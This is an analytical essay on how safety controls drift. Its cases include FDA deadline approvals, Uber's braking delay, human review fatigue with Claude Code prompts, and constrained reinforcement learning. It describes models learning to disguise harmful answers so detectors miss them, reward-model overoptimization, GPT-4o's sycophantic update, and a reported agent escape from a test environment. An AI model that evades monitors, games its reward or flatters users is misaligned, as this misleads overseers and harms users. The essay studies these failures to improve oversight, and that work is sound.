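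But tightening was expensive. Neffenger explained that TSA had budgeted for fewer screeners in 2016 because, more than a year earlier, it had assumed that many more passengers would use the fast lanes. By the spring of 2016, long queues were a national complaint, and in June Roth gave a Senate committee the testimony titled *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016). Stricter screening was not the only cause of the queues, since more people were also flying. Still, an organisation that has cut staff after loosening a control cannot restore the old setting without finding the staff again.

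### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new medicines before companies may sell them. Drug companies pay fees that help fund these reviews, and the agency has target dates for its decisions. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported in 2008 that no law required the FDA to meet these dates, but that Congress considered the agency's performance when renewing its power to collect the fees. The fees covered about half of that year's $680 million review budget.

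That year, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on whether the deadlines affected safety. Of 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004, 97 were approved within the two months before their deadline. Of those 97, 14 per cent later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of the other 216. The problems included withdrawal from the market for safety reasons and a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind a drug's label can carry.

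The FDA immediately objected that it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, also said that the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline. In the study, fewer than a third were, so the two sides probably disagreed about which drugs belonged in which group. The percentages imply about 14 drugs with severe problems in the group approved just before the deadline and six or seven in the other. Moving just four of the 14 to the other group would reduce the ratio between the two rates from more than four to about two.

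In July the journal published a letter from Carpenter. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that he acknowledged mistakes the FDA had pointed out but said the agency's own records also contained errors. In the corrected data, which ran to 2005, 88 drugs had been approved close to the deadline, and 15 per cent of them had severe safety problems. That rate had barely changed, and Carpenter stood by his conclusion.

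A larger follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) supported the earlier study. It found that decisions piled up before deadlines, and that approvals just before a deadline were associated with more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Carpenter led both studies, so the second is not an independent replication. But both have an important advantage over accident reports: they include the drugs that caused no trouble.

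Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and are also more likely to be dangerous. A comparison with drugs approved soon after the deadline helps separate this from the effect of rushing, because those reviews also ran long but the agency hadn't hurried to finish them in time. Even a convincing result would not show that the FDA's standards were gradually declining, because the deadline could cause the same rushed decisions every year. It also wouldn't settle whether deadlines are a mistake, since patients benefit when useful drugs arrive sooner.

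### A one-second delay in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main safety controls were the software's ability to brake and an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over if necessary. The pressure to limit braking came from false positives. A car that brakes hard for a shadow or a plastic bag is unpleasant to ride in, and the car behind may hit it.

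The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that Uber had dealt with this by programming a one-second delay before hard braking. During the delay, the software checked that the hazard was real and the operator had a chance to act. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the car hit her. The delay used up one of those seconds, in which a car at 40 miles an hour travels about 18 metres.

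The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. According to the NTSB, Uber said that the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes couldn't choose between conflicting commands. This explanation is more complicated than the one people often give, which is false alarms. The conflict was a real engineering problem, but switching off the tested system was only one way to solve it. When Volvo simulated the crash, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

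The one-second delay was safer with an alert operator ready to brake, but Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and the operator that night was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and prosecutors charged her but not Uber. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate safety culture as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's limited oversight of testing.

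Uber clearly chose to accept slower responses in exchange for fewer false alarms. It is less clear that the delay was part of a gradual decline, because a designer can make this trade-off once, at the start. To judge whether it was reasonable, we would need to know how many needless emergency stops the delay prevented and how many real hazards it made worse. The crash is one example of a hazard it made worse, but gives no evidence of needless stops prevented. Uber removed the delay after the crash.

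### The comparison with AI companies

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the organisations building advanced AI are predisposed to drift towards failure in the same way. They base this on Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. They draw four mechanisms from these cases and earlier research on organisations: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight.

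The paper finds all four in AI. Companies compete to release models, and the United States competes with China, so safety work looks like an obstacle. When a model passes its tests and causes no catastrophe, people trust both the model and the tests more. Safety researchers may have little influence on release decisions, and several have resigned and complained publicly that products took priority over safety. Finally, the companies write, apply and enforce many of the rules that are supposed to restrain them. The paper compares this to the 737 MAX, where Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the regulator nominally oversaw.

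The last comparison is the easiest to check, because companies publish safety policies that show who has the final say. But *erosion* is an odd word for it. Aviation had a regulator whose independence could decline, whereas AI's oversight institutions are, by the paper's own description, still embryonic. Oversight that was weak from the start may be just as dangerous, but it would need a different remedy.

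The evidence for the other mechanisms varies. Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof in AI companies has shifted to the people arguing for caution, as it did at NASA. They cite four works for this, but three date from 2018 or earlier, including a theoretical model of an AI race. These three can explain why such a shift might happen but cannot show that it has happened in today's companies. The resignations are better evidence, though people who leave in protest are unlikely to be typical of the staff. The paper also cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. That was a serious containment failure, but it does not show that the controls had weakened over time.

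The paper's two accounts of its historical cases are also in tension. It says that the three disasters share a pattern involving all four mechanisms, but later says that mechanisms which "appeared singly in the historical cases" appear together in AI. Having all four sounds alarming if each mechanism was enough to contribute to a disaster alone, but if the disasters needed all four, the cases should show them together. The paper's short case studies don't show which is true.

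Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that they have no conclusive evidence, that AI failures are harder to inspect than a burned O-ring, and that AI companies have thought much more about these risks than NASA or Boeing had. They also say that their cases establish how the dynamics work, "not how often they end in failure". This last point is correct, and the rest of the paper doesn't fully account for how much it weakens the claim that AI companies are predisposed to fail.

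### Choosing cases because they ended badly

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 organisations manage dangerous technology and five of them have a disaster. A researcher studies those five and finds all four mechanisms in each. How much a sixth organisation with the same mechanisms should worry depends on how common those mechanisms are among the 995 organisations that nobody studied.

| | Mechanisms are common | Mechanisms are rare |
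|---|---|---|
| Organisations with all four | 900 | 50 |
| Disasters among them | 5 | 5 |
| Risk if an organisation has them | 0.6% | 10% |

The five case studies would read exactly the same in both worlds. In the first, discovering the mechanisms in an organisation tells you almost nothing, because the average risk was already 0.5 per cent. In the second, it multiplies the risk by twenty. In the notation of probability, where *M* stands for having the mechanisms and *D* for having a disaster,

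P(*D* | *M*) = P(*M* | *D*) × P(*D*) / P(*M*).

Studying disasters lets us estimate the share of them in which the mechanisms were present, but not how common the mechanisms are in general. Production pressure, at least, must be very common, since almost every organisation has deadlines and a budget.

Even the estimate of P(*M* | *D*) is probably too high, because investigators look harder for warning signs after an accident. The paper cites a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review broadens the range of industries, but it covered studies that had already applied the idea of normalized deviance, so it is not surprising that they found examples.

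Studying only cases with the same outcome can hide a real cause as well as exaggerate a false one. NASA's managers compared only the flights with damaged seals and wrongly concluded that temperature didn't matter. Someone who compared only disasters might similarly conclude that a weak safety department made no difference, because some of the organisations had strong ones. Even if every safe organisation had a strong safety department, that comparison wouldn't show it.

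Case studies of disasters are still useful because a single case can show that something is possible. Challenger shows that an organisation can hold its reviews, fill in the forms and still be unsafe. The shuttle case also includes evidence that doesn't depend on hindsight. Before the accident, NASA and Thiokol wrote down how much damage they would accept, and those documents would show the same rising limit if Challenger had landed safely.

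To find out how dangerous the mechanisms are, researchers would need to choose organisations without looking at their outcomes, and include some with few of the mechanisms. Of the older cases, the drug studies come closest, because they also counted approvals away from the deadline and drugs that stayed safe. Nobody has a comparable set of AI companies, because only a few are at the frontier, they copy one another's practices, and a catastrophe may be too rare to count.

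Barkett and colleagues propose a more modest test, tracking how AI companies revise their published safety policies. Revisions should follow new safety information and make thresholds clearer or stronger if the companies are learning, but follow competitors' moves and make the language more permissive if they are normalizing deviance. This could distinguish the two in clear cases, but a rival's release and a new safety finding may arrive in the same month, and good evidence sometimes justifies a looser rule. A policy can also stay strict on paper while managers grant repeated exceptions, as NASA did with its launch constraint. To detect that, researchers would need the companies' records of waivers as well as their policies.

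## What happens to human review when the volume of work grows?

Human reviewers have thresholds too, but nobody sets them. NASA had to issue a waiver each time it flew despite its launch constraint, but a reviewer can start approving things after a glance without leaving any record that the threshold has moved. AI companies rely on people to check much of what their systems do, and the amount of work to check is growing quickly.

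### Rare things are easier to miss

Psychologists study a simple version of this problem by asking people whether an image contains a target. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner set up an artificial baggage check and varied how often a target appeared. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

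In the bell-curve model, a rise from 7 to 30 per cent is like moving the threshold by about one standard deviation. The imaginary company did almost the same damage by raising its filter from 1.5 to 2.5. In the experiment, though, nobody had adjusted a control. People may have learned to expect no target, since always answering "nothing there" is right 99 per cent of the time if targets appear in 1 per cent of images.

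The effect has held up well in later studies. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of targets that appear in a tenth of images or fewer. Training doesn't remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards. Breast cancer screening in North America finds only three or four cancers in every 1,000 women.

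There are several explanations for why people miss rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes evidence that people sometimes get into the habit of pressing the "absent" button and press it too soon. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to attention drifting from the task.

The obvious remedies for missed rare targets have mostly not worked well. In one series of seven experiments, neither slowing people's responses nor having two people search together helped. Only occasional bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on the answers, reduced misses, and they also produced more false alarms. The bursts may therefore have made people more willing to say "yes" without making them better at telling targets from harmless objects. More recent experiments have reduced the effect with rewards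 and motivation.

Making a danger rarer is still worthwhile, because in 1,000 images people would miss about 35 targets at the higher prevalence and only 3 at the lower one. But if reviewers catch 93 per cent of common errors in a test, we shouldn't assume they will do as well with rare ones. This problem gets worse when harmless work grows faster than harmful work, not from higher volume alone. We should expect harmless work to grow faster if AI systems become both busier and more reliable.

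### Clicking "approve"

The low-prevalence effect can occur in someone who is still looking, but in alert fatigue, people receive so many unimportant warnings that they stop reading them. Doctors face it when prescribing software keeps warning them about drug combinations that rarely cause harm. Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when it affects programmers who have to approve Claude Code's actions one by one.

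Users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything out of habit. However, they may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the rejection rate doesn't show that they review plans for safety.

In a test where paid testers each saw one dangerous command, Anthropic found that they refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier that replaces human reviewers in auto mode did not get worse in longer sessions. Unless Anthropic randomly assigned how many prompts each tester saw before the dangerous command, some of the decline among testers could be because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

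Many users have stopped reviewing individual commands. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had at some point turned prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. The share of users who had written an always-allow rule for shell commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Each rule saves a few clicks and seems reasonable, but together the rules remove a large amount of work from review.

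Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves. This is sensible, but its own test suggests that careful review is hard to sustain after dozens of routine prompts. Showing people only the suspicious cases could help. They would have fewer cases to read, and a larger share would be dangerous, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect.

### A company that doubled its output

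*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity through AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly number per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. The median request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

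Human review did not keep up with the volume of work. The number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The company filled much of the gap with AI review, which rose from about 19 to 84 per cent of requests.

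The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Combining the shares with the growth in volume suggests that the number of requests with a human comment rose by roughly two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

Speed figures made this hard to see. The company's slowest requests took increasingly long during 2025, then got faster in early 2026. But He and colleagues found that requests with a commented human review remained slower than before. The overall figure improved because fewer requests were getting that kind of review, and late in the study the company began to approve some automatically after an AI had checked them. This exempts those requests from human review, which may be a good change if the AI catches more than a person who approves without comment would.

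Reviewers did not seem to neglect AI-written code in particular. Compared with other requests by the same author in the same month, requests labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review and received about 9 per cent more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern at 224 organisations involved in AI, where human comments per thousand lines fell for all types of code. Reviewers looked at a smaller share of the AI-assisted requests, but this difference disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests a few very active people caused it.

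Studies of other projects have mixed results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged open-source requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anybody else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that requests from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than requests from humans. Both could be true of the same projects, because a few long discussions can raise the average even if most requests get none.

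### Did the flat revert rate show that review still worked?

At the company with the productivity target, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change stayed about the same, falling slightly. The share merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because lenient reviewers merge more bad code. The revert rate is better evidence, since merging worse code should lead to more reverts.

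The delay between a mistake and its revert could hide some increase in the rate of mistakes, but not a large one. By the time a change is reverted, the company is producing more requests, so each revert is a smaller share of the total. If volume grew steadily to 3.1 times its earlier level in a little over a year, and every revert came three months after the mistake, the lag could hide an increase of slightly more than a quarter. Reverts would have to take about eight months to hide a doubling.

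A more serious problem is that the revert rate mixes several things together:

share of changes reverted = share with a defect × share of defects that review misses × share of missed defects that somebody finds and reverts.

Suppose 10 per cent of changes have a defect, reviewers miss half of those defects, and somebody later reverts 20 per cent of the ones they missed. The revert rate is 1 per cent. If reviewers started missing 80 per cent of defects and their busier colleagues reverted only 12.5 per cent of the missed ones, the revert rate would still be 1 per cent. A flat rate could also have a good cause, such as AI writing cleaner code or automated reviewers catching defects that people used to catch.

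He and colleagues looked for other signs of trouble. Developers were somewhat more likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, so they may have been busier overall. However, the researchers estimate that AI use at its April 2026 level raised bug-fix requests per developer to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones, and fixes may have become easier to count because AI tends to write clearer titles.

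The paper concludes that there was no sudden drop in quality but that hidden costs can't be ruled out, which seems right. This doesn't show that review would still catch a rare and serious flaw, because even a large increase in such flaws would barely change the revert rate. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with many new repositories and no limit on spending for AI tools, and most of its code review was presumably about ordinary software quality.

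### When should a busy team review less?

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, treat this as a problem about queues. An AI system gives each new case a risk score *s* between 0 and 1. The organisation then either lets the AI decide or sends the case to a queue for human review. It should choose human review when

*C*(*s*, *θ*) ≥ *f* + [*V*(*q* + 1, *θ*) − *V*(*q*, *θ*)].

*C* is the expected cost of the AI's mistakes, *θ* is how unreliable the AI currently is, and *f* is the fixed cost of a human review. *V* is the organisation's total expected future cost when *q* cases are in the queue, so the part in brackets is the cost of adding one more case to the queue.

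Adding a case to the review queue costs more as the queue grows, so the threshold for human review should rise too. In the paper's simulation, an AI mistake on a case with score *s* normally costs 50*s*², and a human review costs 2. If adding a case to the queue cost nothing, people should review every case that scores above 0.2, about 66 per cent of all cases. If it cost 6, the threshold would rise to 0.4 and people would review only 23 per cent.

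Standards should tighten when the AI becomes less reliable. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold for human review falls in this case, sending more cases to people, provided that the extra risk from the AI is at least as large as any increase in the penalty for a longer queue. This condition matters because an unreliable AI also creates more work for reviewers. In the simulation, the penalty for mistakes doubles during bad periods. If the penalty for adding to the queue stayed at 6, the threshold would drop from 0.4 to 0.28. But if that penalty rose above 14, the threshold would rise, and people would review fewer cases even though the AI was less reliable.

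Adjusting the threshold can't solve the problem if safety requires people to review more cases on average than they can handle. Either the queue keeps growing or some cases that need review don't get it. The organisation then has to hire more reviewers or accept less work.

An arithmetic error in the paper's simulation shows how easy it is to get this limit wrong. Ten cases arrive each minute, and five reviewers can each handle 1.2 a minute. The paper gives their total capacity as 7.5 cases a minute, but five times 1.2 is 6. If reviewers had to see every case that scored above 0.2, they would receive about 6.6 a minute, which is within the paper's figure but more than they could actually handle.

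The model is a good argument against treating all loosening as erosion, because sending every doubtful case to an overloaded team can delay the most dangerous ones. But the model's threshold comes back down once the queue clears, whereas real organisations may get used to the looser setting. The model also assumes that the organisation knows what the AI's mistakes cost. A company that discovers only one mistake in 100 would estimate the cost at 0.5*s*², which can never exceed the cost of a human review, so it would send no cases to people. The model's reviewers are also perfect no matter how busy they are, an assumption Wang and Rachev suggest relaxing in future work.

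### Safeguards that loosen together

Companies usually combine human review with other safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. As in the earlier example of two teams relaxing their checks, the miss rates multiply. If two independent checks each go from missing 5 per cent of harmful cases to missing 15 per cent, the share that gets past both rises from 0.25 to 2.25 per cent, or nine times as many. With three such checks, the same loosening would let through 27 times as many.

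The result is worse if the checks tend to miss the same cases. When each misses a share *m*, the share that gets past both is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With *m* at 15 per cent and a correlation of 0.5, about 8.6 per cent of harmful cases get through. If the two checks miss exactly the same cases, the figure is 15 per cent, and the second check adds nothing.

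In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) explain why safeguards might loosen together. They used public documents to model a typical frontier AI company whose staff use an AI agent to write code, and analyzed it with three methods from safety engineering. They used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis to look for gaps in who is responsible for what, and Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis to look for ways that instructions could cause harm, for example if somebody shuts down an agent too late. They used Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method to examine how ordinary variations in people's work could combine to cause harm even if nothing breaks.

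Using the last method, they identified a pattern they call correlated control drift. In their model, the same policies govern how developers use the agent, what the agent may do, how people review its code and when the monitoring system raises an alarm. Over weeks and months, exceptions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the number of pull requests grows. Each change makes sense on its own, but all of them respond to the same pressures, including the wish to work faster and fatigue with alerts, so they all reduce protection. For example, a monitoring rule against a rare harm could go years without catching anything and still be worth keeping.

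Another of their patterns is that reviewers who read an AI agent's explanation before or alongside its code may end up checking whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Anthropic saw a related problem with its auto mode classifier, which was worse at spotting overstepping when it could see the agent's messages and the results of its actions. Anthropic now hides both from it. The classifier is a model, so this doesn't prove that human reviewers are misled in the same way, but it makes that more plausible.

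Carlucci and colleagues say they had no operational data and have not confirmed that any of this happens in practice. They also used a language model to suggest candidate patterns, which they then reviewed, so their analysis is best read as a list of things to check. The example of the company that doubled its output supports only part of it. Human review there became thinner, but automated review expanded at the same time, so the company's safeguards did not all loosen together.

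Anthropic's test of dangerous commands gives some direct evidence that human testers tend to miss the same cases as the classifier. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. If the testers' decisions had been independent of the classifier's, they should have caught about 16 of those, but by Anthropic's figures they caught 6. Adding the testers to the classifier would have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent. People might add more in real work, because they know what they asked for. In most of the earlier misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

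A company that notices its safeguards have loosened still needs someone with the authority to tighten them. Carlucci and colleagues found that published policies and other public documents let a senior safety officer allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but don't name anyone who can pause or restrict a model already in use if confidence in it falls. The gap is narrower than the paper's summary suggests, because its table also lists the safety officer as able to restrict the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. The researchers claim only that outsiders can't tell who can pause a model, not that companies have nobody who can.

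## How does a system trained on approval weaken its own safety constraints?

Training a system against a filter can change the scores that harmful cases get, whereas a manager who loosens the filter only moves the threshold. The imaginary filter with a threshold of 1.5 missed 7 per cent of harmful cases because their scores centred on 3. Suppose training rewards a model for getting answers past that filter, and the model learns to phrase harmful answers so that their scores centre on 1. The filter now misses 69 per cent of them, although its threshold and false-positive rate are unchanged.

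A model can weaken its safety constraints without intending to. Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores called rewards, and whatever raises the score becomes more common, including harmful behaviour that the safety signal misses. People often like being agreed with, so training on their approval can encourage sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and affirm the user.

### Meeting the limit on paper

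A common way to keep such a system safe is to let it earn as much reward as it can while holding violations of a safety rule to an allowed rate *d*. If *R* is the average reward, *m* the measured rate of violations and *λ* a penalty weight, the learner maximises

*R* − *λ*(*m* − *d*).

The training algorithm also keeps adjusting the weight:

new *λ* = max(0, *λ* + *η*(*m* − *d*)),

where *η* is a small step size. The penalty gets heavier while measured violations are above the limit and lighter while they are below it. A weight above zero therefore settles only when *m* = *d*.

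Now suppose the detector catches only a fraction *q* of violations and raises no false alarms. If the true rate is *v*, the measured rate is *qv*, so the system settles where *qv* = *d*, or

*v* = *d*/*q*.

With *d* at 1 per cent and *q* at 0.1, the algorithm is working as designed, but the true rate is 10 per cent while the dashboard shows 1 per cent.

The effect of a fall in *q* depends on how much the learner gains from breaking the rule. Suppose the reward from violations is *v*(0.4 − *v*), so that without a penalty the learner would break the rule in 20 per cent of its answers. With a penalty, the learner settles where the extra reward from one more violation equals the penalty for it, so 0.4 − 2*v* = *λq*.

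| Share of violations detected | True rate | Dashboard | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 0.38 |
| 50% | 2% | 1% | 0.72 |
| 20% | 5% | 1% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 2.0 |
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 0 |
| 2% | 20% | 0.4% | 0 |

The rate shown on the dashboard stays at 1 per cent while the true rate rises twentyfold, and then the displayed rate improves. The penalty weight rises for a while, which might alert somebody, but then drops to zero. A weight of zero could mean that the model has become safe or that the detector has stopped working.

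If *q* drops suddenly from 100 to 10 per cent, the violation rate on the dashboard first falls to 0.1 per cent, because the model's behaviour hasn't changed yet. This rate is below the limit, so the algorithm reduces the penalty. Violations then increase until the dashboard rate returns to the limit, and the system settles at a true rate of 10 per cent.

Training can also lower *q* without any fault in the detector. Suppose the detector catches 90 per cent of plain violations and 5 per cent of disguised ones. If the two are equally common, *q* is 47.5 per cent and the true rate settles at about 2.1 per cent. But a plain violation draws, on average, 18 times the penalty of a disguised one, so training favours disguise. Once nine in ten violations are disguised, *q* is 13.5 per cent and the true rate is about 7.4 per cent. A heavier penalty weight increases the difference between the two penalties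 and so strengthens the pressure towards disguise.

A developer who knew *q* could correct for it by setting the dashboard limit at *qd* instead of *d*, but would have to measure *q* again as the model changes. False positives cause the opposite problem. If the detector flags a share *f* of harmless answers, and *f* is greater than *d*, the dashboard reading stays above the limit even when the model does nothing wrong. The weight then keeps rising, and training favours the responses the detector is least likely to flag, such as refusals.

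Penalties can fail even when developers count the harm correctly. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and an allowed harm of zero. The safe action earns no reward and does no harm, while the unsafe one earns a reward of 1 and does 1 unit of harm. The learner relies on a cost model to predict harm, and that model predicts zero for both actions. Real violations keep raising the penalty weight, but the weight multiplies a predicted harm of zero, so no weight is large enough to steer the learner towards the safe action.

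Underestimated harm also matters outside such toy examples. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies it as a key reason why constrained learners break their limits during training. The paper's remedy stores dangerous situations the learner has already met and adds a penalty for approaching similar ones. This significantly reduced violations with little loss of performance, though it can only help with dangers the system has recognised at least once.

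### A constrained language model

In *Safe RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the adjustable penalty to the language model Alpaca-7B. Paid raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the helpfulness judgements and a cost model to predict the harmlessness judgements. They compared a penalty weight that adjusted during training with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The very low and very high fixed weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable weight.

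After three rounds of constrained training, human labellers judged 2.45 per cent of the model's answers on the researchers' test set harmful, down from 53.08 per cent, and raters also found the model more helpful. This shows that optimising for approval doesn't have to erode safety when a separate signal measures harm.

However, the constraint is weaker than it sounds because it applies only to the average cost score. If nine answers each score −2 and a tenth scores +8, the average is −1, which looks safe even though one answer is clearly harmful. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to meet the limit, but switched to an average because guaranteeing each answer was too hard. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that either require the limit to hold with high confidence or constrain the whole distribution of costs.

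The cost model correctly classified 95.62 per cent of answers in the first round, but 84.54 and 85.88 per cent in the next two. The researchers trained a new cost model each round, and from the second round they added prompts designed to make the current language model misbehave. The decline is consistent with training making harmful answers harder to detect, but the harder test cases could explain all of it.

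A later re-test was much less favourable. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, gave the Safe RLHF model 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests as innocent ones, and classified 98 of its answers as unsafe, compared with 14 for their own model. However, they scored both models with the cost model they had used to train their own, which gave their model an advantage. When human raters compared the two models' answers to 1,172 prompts, they judged the new model less harmful in 677 cases and more harmful in 455, a much smaller difference.

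Pandit and colleagues also found that the old cost model flagged many harmless answers. It rated only 94 of 1,000 answers by the Safe RLHF model as safe, although human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were. It seemed to react to words such as "dangerous" even in a refusal. Their alternative trains the cost model on plain safe-or-unsafe labels and uses a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. This removes the need to adjust the penalty's weight, but it doesn't penalize harm that the cost model scores as zero.

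### Goodhart's law, with numbers

These failures are examples of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It ranked pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models to predict its rankings. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

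They used two methods. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In both cases, they measured how far the answers had moved from the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. If *s* is the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed these formulas:

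- best-of-*n*: *R*(*s*) = *s*(*α* − *βs*)
- reinforcement learning: *R*(*s*) = *s*(*α* − *β* ln *s*)

Here *α* describes how quickly answers improve at first, and *β* describes how quickly further optimisation undoes the gain. Setting the slope to zero gives the best stopping point, which is *s* = *α*/(2*β*) for best-of-*n* and *s* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1) for reinforcement learning. With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when the proxy picks the best of about 150 answers, and falls to about 0.66 when it picks the best of 60,000. The proxy's score keeps rising, so a developer watching only that score would see no reason to stop.

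Gao and colleagues consider several possible reasons for the decline in the true score. If the proxy is the true score plus random noise, some of the apparent improvement is luck, but under simple assumptions the true score keeps rising, so noise alone would not explain a decline. Another possibility is that longer answers are usually better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it long after extra length stops helping. A capable model could also manipulate the proxy deliberately. The researchers thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might fail for stronger ones.

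*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

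√min(ln *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the allowed KL divergence. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable improvement by only about 40 per cent. Allowing the model to move much further than ln *M* adds risk without adding much benefit.

Both experiments used a reward model as the final judge, so they measured how well a proxy predicts the judge, but not whether the judge was right. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. It is central to training on approval, because a proxy could predict users' ratings perfectly and still reward flattery if users rate flattery highly.

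### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

This happened in a widely used product when OpenAI released a flattering update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Besides adding users' ratings to the reward, the company had also been working on the model's use of memory and more recent data. It usually tested such changes separately, combined them and then evaluated the result.

According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial individually. Together, such changes could still outweigh the primary reward signal. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than a candid one on the primary signal, and two changes each give flattery an extra 0.6 points. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.4, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, and training starts to favour it.

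Pre-release checks did not catch this. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. But the A/B metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had just added to the training reward. A model that had learned to earn approval should score well on those ratings even if its answers were no better, so the A/B result was weak evidence of improvement.

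The expert testers mainly had doubts about tone and style. Nobody specifically flagged sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time. The company had no release test for sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so a model that encouraged an ordinary user's bad decision could pass.

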